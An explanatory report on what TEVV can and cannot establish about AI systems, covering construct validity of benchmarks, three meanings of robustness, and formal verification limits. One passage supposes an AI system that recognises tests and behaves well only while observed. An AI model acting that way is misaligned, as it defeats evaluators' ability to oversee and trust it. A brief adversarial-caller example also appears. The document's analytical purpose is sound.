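# Which qualities of AI systems can be assessed by testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and which cannot

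## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation are, and what they require of a quality

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) are the activities people use to establish how far a system meets stated objectives. They support safety and quality rules in medical care, manufacturing and nuclear energy, and buyers and regulators now expect them for artificial intelligence as well. People want to know whether an AI system is accurate, robust (able to keep working when conditions change), fair, safe, ethical and trustworthy.

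Each quality of an AI system requires its own set of measurements, and the right measurement can change with the setting in which the system works. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Most of that work measured accuracy and robustness, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use in place of "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.) NIST lists further characteristics that a trustworthy system needs, among them privacy, safety, security, explainability and the mitigation of harmful bias.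 Whether a system "passed TEVV" can therefore be answered only for a specified quality and use.

### The four activities

People often use "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" (together, TEVV) interchangeably. The definitions below follow NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV. Much of the *Outline*'s wording comes from existing international standards. The example used here is a dental practice that wants a computer to answer its phone and book appointments.

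Evaluation is the general term for determining, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. The evaluator must define and document both the criteria and the method. The dental practice evaluates three suppliers' assistants when it compares them on price, trial calls and other dentists' opinions, and writes down how it weighed each factor.

Verification is evaluation that checks whether a system meets the specification its builders worked to. A specification states required behaviour exactly enough for someone to check it. If the contract requires the assistant to answer calls within two seconds and never give two patients the same slot, the supplier verifies those two things. It needs the contract and the system to do this, but doesn't need to know anything about the patients.

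Validation checks whether a system meets the needs of a particular intended use. NIST points out that this requires knowledge of the use, its context and the organisation's own requirements. The dental practice validates the assistant by checking whether its own callers, including those who are hard of hearing or want to cancel, end up with the right diary entry. An assistant can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if nobody thought to include cancellations in the contract, the supplier could deliver exactly what the practice ordered and callers would still be unable to cancel.

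Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. NIST defines it as the strictly specified determination of one or more measurable characteristics by a repeatable procedure. Before a characteristic can be tested, someone has to operationalise it, which means turning it into a concrete task, a set of cases and a scoring rule. The supplier might play 500 recorded calls to the assistant and count the calls for which it enters the right date. Anyone else using the same recordings and scoring rule should get nearly the same count.

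A test can serve as verification if the contract sets a minimum score on those 500 calls, and as validation if the recordings come from this practice. Evaluation can also be done without a test, through interviews, a review of documents or a week of sitting beside the receptionist. NIST expects evaluators to mix methods, for instance by interviewing users about their needs and then building a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) based on the answers. So evaluators may still be able to assess a quality that cannot be tested, though less precisely.

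### The limits NIST acknowledges

NIST's outline devotes considerable space to the limits of TEVV. The most basic is that evaluators cannot operationalise some requirements well enough to verify them or turn them into testable criteria. If the dental practice's contract asks for a "considerate" assistant, the supplier has nothing to verify until somebody replaces that word with something countable, such as how often the assistant interrupts, and the supplier then verifies only the rate of interruptions.

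Other characteristics are testable in theory but not feasible to test. NIST mentions the combinatorial explosion of situations that an evaluator of a complex system might want to cover. If calls to the practice differ in ten respects, and each respect has ten variants, there are ten billion kinds of call, and an evaluator who tried one every second would need more than 300 years. Evaluators may also be unable to get the information they need. Training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. The developer who understands a model is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, and end users lack the developer's technical insight.

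NIST goes further, saying that some heavily debated issues, including some that concern ethical behaviour, "may never be fully addressable by TEVV methods". The outline gives no argument for this. The word "fully" leaves room for partial answers, and NIST does not extend the claim to all issues related to ethical behaviour.

AI makes the ordinary difficulties of evaluation worse. Engineers usually cope with a complicated machine by splitting it into parts, checking each part and then checking how the parts fit together. NIST describes three levels at which this breaks down for many AI systems:

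- The component at the core, a large model, is itself too complex for anyone to analyse its behaviour readily.
- Because that behaviour is hard to predict, engineers struggle to reason about its effect on the software they build on top of it.
- People and organisations interact with the finished system in ways that differ from one setting to the next, so a system that worked well in one evaluation may not do so elsewhere.

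NIST concludes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that evaluators will often report tendencies or likelihoods. It also treats results as valid only for the time of testing, because the world around a system changes and some systems keep learning after release.

Better methods seem likely to push back these limits for part of the list. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of presentation slides, sorts topics by how ready they are for standardisation. Methods and metrics for TEVV are in the top group, as urgent and ready. Datasets for testing need more scientific work first, and explainability and interpretability need "significant foundational work". This ranking assumes that topics can move up. More money or computing power also helps with the ten billion calls,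 but neither helps much with a quality whose meaning people dispute, which is where NIST writes "may never".

Evaluators can get around some of the limits by leaving a concept abstract and asking people about it. In NIST's example, an evaluator can break user satisfaction into narrow metrics for automated testing or ask about it as a whole in a survey. The survey tends to cost more and be less reliable, meaning that its results vary more when it is repeated. The narrow metrics are more reliable but leave out part of what people mean by satisfaction.

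### Where the outline stands

The outline is part of Zero Drafts, a pilot project in which NIST writes preliminary drafts with public comment and then offers them to the organisations that make standards. It is not a standard under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition that NIST quotes, which requires a document to be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body.

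NIST has been slow to develop the outline into a full draft. It released the outline on 29 July 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025), and asked for comments by 12 September. In March 2026 it was still turning the outline into text. On 29 May it announced that a task group of its AI consortium, a body of outside organisations that work with the agency, would take up the TEVV draft. The NIST project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still lists the TEVV document as a "draft outline". The pilot's other document, on how developers should describe models and datasets to the public, came out as a full draft that month. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) identifies it as the first document the pilot released.

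The definitions of the four TEVV terms could still change. NIST has to publish a draft, revise it after comments and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. If that subcommittee takes the proposal up, its members can change it as they see fit, and NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft published in August, sets out a four-stage method for building assessments to fit an organisation's needs, and its first request to readers was for comments on how to define the same four terms. Still, a complete reversal looks unlikely, because the definitions of verification and validation take their wording from ISO 9000 and the definition of testing draws on the ISO 17000 family.

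### Five conditions for an assessable quality

NIST offers no checklist for deciding whether evaluators can assess a given quality, but we can derive five conditions from the outline's requirements for definitions, measurable characteristics, correct responses, samples and stable conditions. Evaluators can still study a quality that fails one of these conditions, but their results will establish less than they otherwise could.

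First, the people who will rely on the result must agree on what the quality is. Ethical behaviour does not meet this requirement. Suppose one appointment is left today, and the assistant must choose between the patient who rang first and the patient in more pain. Two evaluators can agree on every fact in the transcript and still disagree about whether the assistant acted well, and reading more transcripts would not resolve their disagreement.

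An evaluator must also be able to observe some sign of the quality. Conscious experience most clearly fails this requirement. When the assistant tells a caller that it is sorry about her toothache, nobody knows how to tell from that sentence whether it feels anything. Even where a sign exists, it may capture only part of the quality. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is named after. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether a system is secure but examines only the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure on which the model runs.

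Scoring requires a reference answer, the judgement that counts as correct. For an appointment date, the recording of the call supplies it. Suppose instead that the owner of the dental practice asks an AI system whether to open a second branch. Most people would accept that good strategic advice leaves the practice better off than the alternative would have, and evaluators can read the recommendation. But the owner will see the outcome of only one of the two choices, so nobody can confidently mark the recommendation right or wrong. Evaluators can ask experienced dentists instead, but the score then measures agreement with those dentists, which may differ from how good the advice is.

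Testing also requires a suitable sample of cases. NIST warns that probabilistic findings carry over to real use only if the sample allows it. The dental practice is well placed to meet this condition, since it can record its own calls for a month and sample from those. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot meet it for safety across all of the model's uses, because many of those uses do not exist at release and the developer may never hear of others. The developer can measure the rate of harmful answers on its own set of questions, but it cannot check how closely those questions resemble the model's other uses, so it cannot tell how far the rate holds elsewhere.

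Finally, the system has to behave in use as it did in the test. A kitchen scale works the same way in the factory and at home, but an AI system may behave differently because its surroundings differ or because it has changed since the test. A system that can recognise a test is a harder problem, since it could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Good conduct when unobserved therefore fails this requirement, because an evaluator has to observe the system to assess it, unless the system cannot detect that it is being observed.

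### Four strengths of result

A quality can meet these conditions to different degrees, so this report uses four levels of strength for results instead of just "assessed" and "not assessed". The scale is meant to help readers and is not an official standard.

| Strength | What the evaluator has | The dental assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | An argument or an exhaustive check that covers every case, under stated assumptions | The booking database cannot hold two patients in one slot |
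| Estimated with a stated error | A rate measured on a sample of cases, with a margin | The assistant enters the right date in 94% of calls, give or take two percentage points |
| Indicated | Evidence that points in one direction, without a defensible margin for the quality itself | Most patients in a survey call the assistant considerate |
| Not assessed | No evidence that bears on the quality | Nobody checked whether callers with strong accents get the right appointment as often as others |

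How strong a result is as evidence depends on the quality it is used to assess. The patient survey could give a good estimate, with a margin of error, of how many patients call the assistant considerate, but it is only an indication that the assistant is considerate.

Proof gives the strongest result but usually the narrowest one. The guarantee about the database covers double bookings, not whether the assistant heard the caller's name correctly. It also no longer holds if an assumption fails, for example if a receptionist keeps a second diary on paper.

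On this scale, a result counts as estimated only if it has a margin of uncertainty calculated by a suitable method. A benchmark score without one counts as indicated, however many decimal places it has. AI evaluators are still settling on methods for calculating this margin, and NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The trade news site ExecutiveGov describes a NIST publication on generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can treat differences between individual test questions as a separate source of variation. When specified correctly, these models quantify the uncertainty of a benchmark result more precisely than the simpler methods still in common use.

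An evaluator may report a quality as "not assessed", which is neither a pass nor a fail, for two reasons. The evaluator may have lacked the time or money to test the system on callers with strong accents, in which case the practice can ask for another 500 recordings. Or the quality may not meet one of the five conditions, in which case more recordings will not help and the practice has to decide without a test result. NIST wants evaluation reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, and a buyer needs to know which reason applies.

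## Turning the name of a quality into a measurement

To measure a quality such as robustness, harmlessness or fairness, an evaluator has to make a series of choices, and each one leaves out part of the word's ordinary meaning. The score can therefore be accurate but cover much less than its name suggests.

### From a word to a number

Social scientists have faced this problem for decades. Political scientists, for example, measure democracy and ideology, although nobody can observe either directly and people disagree about what both words mean. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of work, because "reasoning" and "stereotyping" are just as abstract and contested. They borrow a framework from political science that separates four things: the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures what the definition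 describes, and the resulting measurements.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. An evaluator who wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces first has to define it and choose which groups to include, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Two readers could apply a definition like "text with dehumanising or offensive associations" differently, so the evaluator looks in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that readers can recognise, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The definition also has to state how the patterns combine. Wallach and colleagues add up the occurrences, which treats comparisons with an object and with a disease as equally demeaning.

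The evaluator builds the instrument only after that. Someone has to read the chatbot's answers and count the patterns. Sociolinguists may be best at spotting them, members of the groups have experience that linguists lack, and crowdworkers (people who label data online for small payments) probably cost least. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find out where they disagree. The evaluator also has to decide which answers to collect, since a chatbot's answers about train times are a poor guide to what it writes when asked for a joke. Finally, the evaluator has to check that the total reflects demeaning text and not, say, rude text in general.

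Many researchers build a test for a quality without first defining the quality precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, came with only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own. People disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so the scores mix the two views.

Writing the definition down separately from the scoring software also lets more people criticise it. A disability campaigner can't easily inspect the software, but she can read a list of patterns and point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

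### Checking what the score means

An evaluator should check reliability early, because a score that changes whenever someone repeats the test is poor evidence of anything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compares some of its rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where a model had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. The likely cause is that only HELM showed the models worked examples first. Both figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies.

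A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Counting the words in a chatbot's answers gives the same total every time, but the total doesn't show whether the answers are harmless. Evaluators therefore look for several kinds of evidence of validity.

Content validity means that the test covers all the important parts of the quality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model calculates with large numbers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the typical failure as covering only the part of a quality that is easy to measure.

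Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. Having a model shop on a mock website, using requests collected from real customers, is closer to real use than having it answer questions about an invented conversation. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

A measure has predictive validity if its scores forecast something outside the test. Demeaning text about a group often appears when the user has mentioned that group, so Wallach and colleagues suggest using the scores of individual answers to predict which user messages mentioned a group. If the scores can't do this, either the definition of demeaning text or the counting is probably wrong.

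Convergent validity requires measures of the same quality to agree. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, tended to rank models in similar orders. But for safety qualities such as bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks meant to measure the same quality had correlations near or below zero. A buyer could therefore pick the "least biased" model on one benchmark and find it near the bottom on another.

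Discriminant validity requires that a measure not agree too closely with measures of something else. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that commercial developers publish with a new model.

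Weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that any of them is bad, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together.

### Three meanings of robustness

Evaluators use "robustness" to mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. The assistant that answers a dental practice's phone is again an example.

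One meaning is that rewording a request without changing its sense doesn't change the result. "Tuesday at three" and "three o'clock on Tuesday" should produce the same diary entry. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this stability and measures how little a model's outputs change when its input changes slightly. To test it, the supplier could rewrite each of its 500 recorded requests in four ways and count how often all five versions produce the same entry. This test doesn't measure accuracy, because an assistant that enters the same wrong date for all five versions still counts as stable.

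Robustness can also mean resistance to deliberate attack, for example by a caller who tries to make the assistant reveal another patient's appointment. Here the average matters less than the worst case, because an attacker will use whatever works best. The same work defines it as

$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks under consideration and Risk is the damage the evaluator expects from attack $a$. The symbol "sup" picks out the highest risk in the set. Suppose three attacks have risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant's robustness is then 0.40, although averaging the three risks would have given 0.75. An evaluator can try only some of the possible attacks and may miss the worst one, so a test of this kind tends to make a system look more robust than it is.

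Finally, robustness can mean that a system still performs well when the conditions of use change. To measure this, the evaluator has to test the system on cases from the new conditions and compare the results with those from the old ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists long inputs and conversations with many turns among the changes that still cause problems for language models.

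A system can pass the rewording test and still fail when conditions change. Suppose that for 98% of the requests, the assistant makes the same entry for all five versions, and nearly all the entries are right. The practice then starts treating children. Parents ring to book three children at once, change their minds halfway through and stay on the line for ten minutes, and the assistant gets only 70% of these bookings right. The rewording test could not have revealed the problem, because it changed the words of each request but kept every call short and about one patient. A supplier who reported "98% robust" would have misled the practice, even though the figure was accurate.

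NIST has published real scores that diverge in a similar way. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. NIST gave the applications fixed prompts, had people attack them on purpose (red teaming) and had people use them for everyday tasks (field testing). It wanted to measure "contextual robustness", meaning how well a system maintains its performance across real situations and users' expectations. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives three example results for how far the applications met the requirements of their intended use. Scores run up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

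| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because each application had a different task. The TV guide did best on fixed prompts and worst in field testing. NIST had only three fixed prompts for it, all about the series *Friends*. In field testing, its risk scores on the users' questionnaire were 0 for revealing spoilers but 5 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. But fixed prompts can also be the harder test. The meal planner did worst on them, perhaps because several were demanding, with requirements that included nut allergies and coeliac disease.

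Even resistance to attack covers several qualities. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that rank or score texts. Training them to withstand word-swapping attacks did not reliably protect them against attacks that insert new content, and seemed to make some models more vulnerable to those attacks. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that the ranking of different kinds of change by how much they disrupted language models depended on the measure, and recommends using several together. A claim of robustness is informative only if it specifies the change that the system withstood.

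### How often researchers follow these steps

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and human reviewers kept 445. Then 29 experts recorded what each paper measured, its tasks and scoring rules, and what its authors claimed. For GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

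Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers offered a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

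*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the same review and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. This goes too far, because a benchmark may be valid even if nobody has published evidence for it, and a contested definition still helps readers if the authors state it clearly. Given the figures, though, a buyer cannot assume that a benchmark measures what its title names.

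Two reviewers assessed each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, especially for matters of judgement such as whether a definition is contested, but only a very large error could turn 16.0% into a majority. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that developers never publish. Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST have since made a similar complaint about AI evaluations in general, writing in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid.

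Wallach and colleagues report that some practitioners see no need for more rigour because current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. A rough measure may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether this month's model beats last month's, but not for a hospital or regulator that sees "bias" in a benchmark's title and bases a decision on the score. Other practitioners object to the time and cost. Wallach and colleagues reply that writing down assumptions is little work for people who have already thought about them, and that outside experts are most useful when evaluators are writing the definition and checking the results. They have no firm answer on how much validity is enough, except that evaluators should demand more evidence when the stakes are higher.

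### Putting a number on validity

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used many models' scores on 19 kinds of task to estimate how well benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores. A single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and larger models tended to score higher on it. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explained some of what had looked like general ability.

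Kearns's own statistical model, which takes size into account, replaced the dominant factor with two large ones, explaining 41% and 36% of the variance. But a version that rescaled the scores the same way and ignored size gave almost the same split. The number of "abilities" researchers find therefore depends partly on how they process the scores.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure something different from general skill at tests, and got opposite answers from two standard checks on the same data. The data came from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them work benchmarks. Factor analysis suggested not, since those four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each work benchmark from the other eleven, using the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Predictions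 based on three factors were slightly better than predictions based on one, which suggests that a single general score misses something, but the advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods. Neither check used evidence from actual workplaces, so a buyer still wouldn't know whether a high score means useful work.

Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's scoring method can matter more than the quality it tests. Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-text answers resembled each other more than they resembled benchmarks that tested the same quality but scored it differently. A high score may therefore partly reflect a style of answer that the marking model tends to score highly.

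Calculations like these work well for exposing suspicious benchmarks, such as BBQ accuracy, but they cannot yet confirm that a benchmark is good. Ideally, researchers would validate a new benchmark against one already known to be valid, and few if any of those exist.

### Asking people instead

When narrow metrics would lose too much of a quality, evaluators can survey users instead, as NIST suggests for user satisfaction. If a dental practice uses an AI assistant, for example, patients' answers can show that it is polite and correct but makes them feel rushed, which nobody at the practice had thought to measure.

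Leaving a concept broad makes its measurement less precise. If patients rate the assistant from 1 to 7, one patient's 5 may be another's 6, and those who reply may be unusually pleased or annoyed. A fall in the average from 5.6 to 5.4 could mean that the assistant got worse or that different people answered. The supplier also can't learn from the average what to fix. NIST adds that leaving a concept broad can narrow the choice of methods, take longer and reduce validity.

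People who judge the same system can also reach different conclusions. In field testing, the TV guide's risk score was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on expert annotators' labels. The travel planner's scores were 1.67 from users and 3.06 from annotators. NIST averaged the two to get its field-testing scores. Averaging hides the fact that users who wanted a helpful answer and experts who checked it against a list of rules were judging different things.

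The experts, too, often struggled to tell whether an application had broken its rules. When NIST first asked them, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

### Qualities that are easy to measure

Speed, accuracy on a defined task and calibration are much easier to measure, because people broadly agree on what they mean and evaluators can observe them directly or check the system's outputs against known right answers.

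The dental practice can measure speed with a clock, but it has to decide whether to report the average wait or the slowest one in a hundred, and whether to test one call at a time or fifty at once. NIST's outline gives the example of sending a system many queries together to see how it performs under load. Once the practice has stated its choices, a result such as "two seconds" needs no further interpretation.

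Accuracy is simple to measure when the task has a reference answer, as entering appointment dates does. The result needs little defence because the evaluator claims nothing beyond performance on that task. Keller and colleagues warn about giving such a result a broader name, as when a model's accuracy at answering mathematics problems becomes its "mathematical reasoning". The number is the same, but the broader claim needs evidence of validity that the narrower one did not.

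An accuracy test can also stop helping a buyer choose between the best models, though its scores may still be correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to rank the models reliably.

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence for each of 200 diary entries. It is well calibrated at that level if 180 are correct, but overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 150 are. The evaluator repeats this for other confidence levels and averages the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more entries. The evaluator needs only the stated confidence and the right dates. Good calibration doesn't make a system accurate, since an assistant that always states 60% confidence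 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But the practice can at least have the receptionist check every entry below a chosen confidence level.

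## What can be proved about an AI system, and what cannot

An accuracy score describes the cases an evaluator tried. Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a certain quality in every case the specification covers, including untested ones. It requires an exact definition of that quality and, so far, a fairly small or simple system.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that checks a model against an exact specification, which gives a range of inputs and a condition that the model's output must meet for all of them. The verifier may prove that the condition always holds, find a counterexample (an input in the range whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time or memory before doing either.

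Researchers most often check local robustness. Suppose $f$ is an image classifier and $x$ is an image, stored as a list of numbers. The classifier is locally robust at $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

This means that every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$, where distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each colour value in an image can change by at most one of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. As in the rewording test, a system that gives the same wrong answer every time still passes.

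### A small proof by intervals

A verifier can't try every input in a continuous range, so it calculates with the whole range at once. Suppose a tiny model has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and computes $2a - b$. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ the output is 1.5. The specification requires an output of at least 1 even if each input is off by up to 0.1, so $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest possible output is $2 \times 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$ and the largest is $2 \times 1.1 - 0.4 = 1.8$. Since the smallest is above 1, this proves that the model meets the specification.

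If the inputs can be off by 0.2, the output lies in [0.9, 2.1]. Some of that range is below 1, so the proof fails. Here the inputs $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$ are a real counterexample, because they give an output of 0.9.

Interval bounds can also be too loose. Suppose a model computes $x - x$, with $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as if they could differ and gives [−0.2, 0.2]. If the specification requires the output to stay within 0.1 of zero, the model meets it, but the method can't prove that it does. Real networks have the same problem throughout, because the neurons in one layer depend on the same inputs and the next layer adds and subtracts their results. Aws Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, though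 they work well in practice.

One remedy is to keep the bounds as formulas in $x$, so that $x - x$ cancels. Another is to split the range. The interval method gives [−0.1, 0.1] both for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.0 and for $x$ between 1.0 and 1.1, so a single split proves the property. The best current verifiers combine both methods.

### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on the 3,373 questions of the main track. Each question had a network, a specification and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results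 on six of the 24 sets of questions.

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
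| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a verifier succeeds doesn't depend only on the network's size. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network, although some allowed only a few pixels to change. It left 77 questions open for a transformer less than a thousandth of that size, even though the number of layers had been cut to make verification easier. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound tightly. The transformer questions were also harder than a random sample, because those that a simple method could settle had been removed.

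Most of the image proofs cover only one picture and its close variants, so a verifier that proves 139 such properties has proved nothing about other pictures.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers had removed most of the questions with counterexamples, so this set is poor at exposing false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a proof about a borderline case may not hold when the network runs. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

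### Why language models are out of reach

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, so it checks layers one at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole model from end to end, using the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It allows tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token (a word or word fragment). These changes are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover swapping even one word. The result also relies on an error estimate from samples, doubled for safety, so it falls short of a strict proof.

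A faster verifier would still need a suitable specification. A slight shift in an image's colours doesn't change what the image shows, but adding "don't" to "book Tuesday" reverses its meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes of meaning. According to the same paper, proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

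Without a measure of distance between words, Ladner and Althoff listed synonyms for each word and enclosed their numerical representations in one region. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. No verifier can prove a property that is false, so none could prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

Evaluators can verify a small part of a language system. In the competition's sentence classifiers, an unverified language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for instance by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The specification requires the small network to give the same answer for every point in a box around the numbers for one sentence's paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, and a counterexample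 may be a point in the box that matches no sentence.

Proofs can also cover probabilities, if the rule is checkable and the prompt is fixed. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's output obeys a rule. Suppose the dental practice's assistant must write dates in a set format. For one request, the verifier finds valid outputs with a total probability of 0.90 and invalid ones with a total of 0.04. It hasn't examined the remaining 0.06, so the probability of a valid date lies between 0.90 and 0.96. This range is proved, whereas a margin from random sampling holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The proof applies only to that request.

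### Hard in the worst case

Faster computers would not remove all of the difficulty. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow a linear formula within each of many regions. This is usually because their neurons use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is then in one of two states, and verification is easy once all the states are fixed. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. The collision-avoidance networks in the table have 300 neurons, which allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

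Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether such a network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is easy to check once found, but a method that quickly settled the question for every network would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One set of questions in the competition starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy all the conditions, and the second rises above 0 if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Finding inputs that make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

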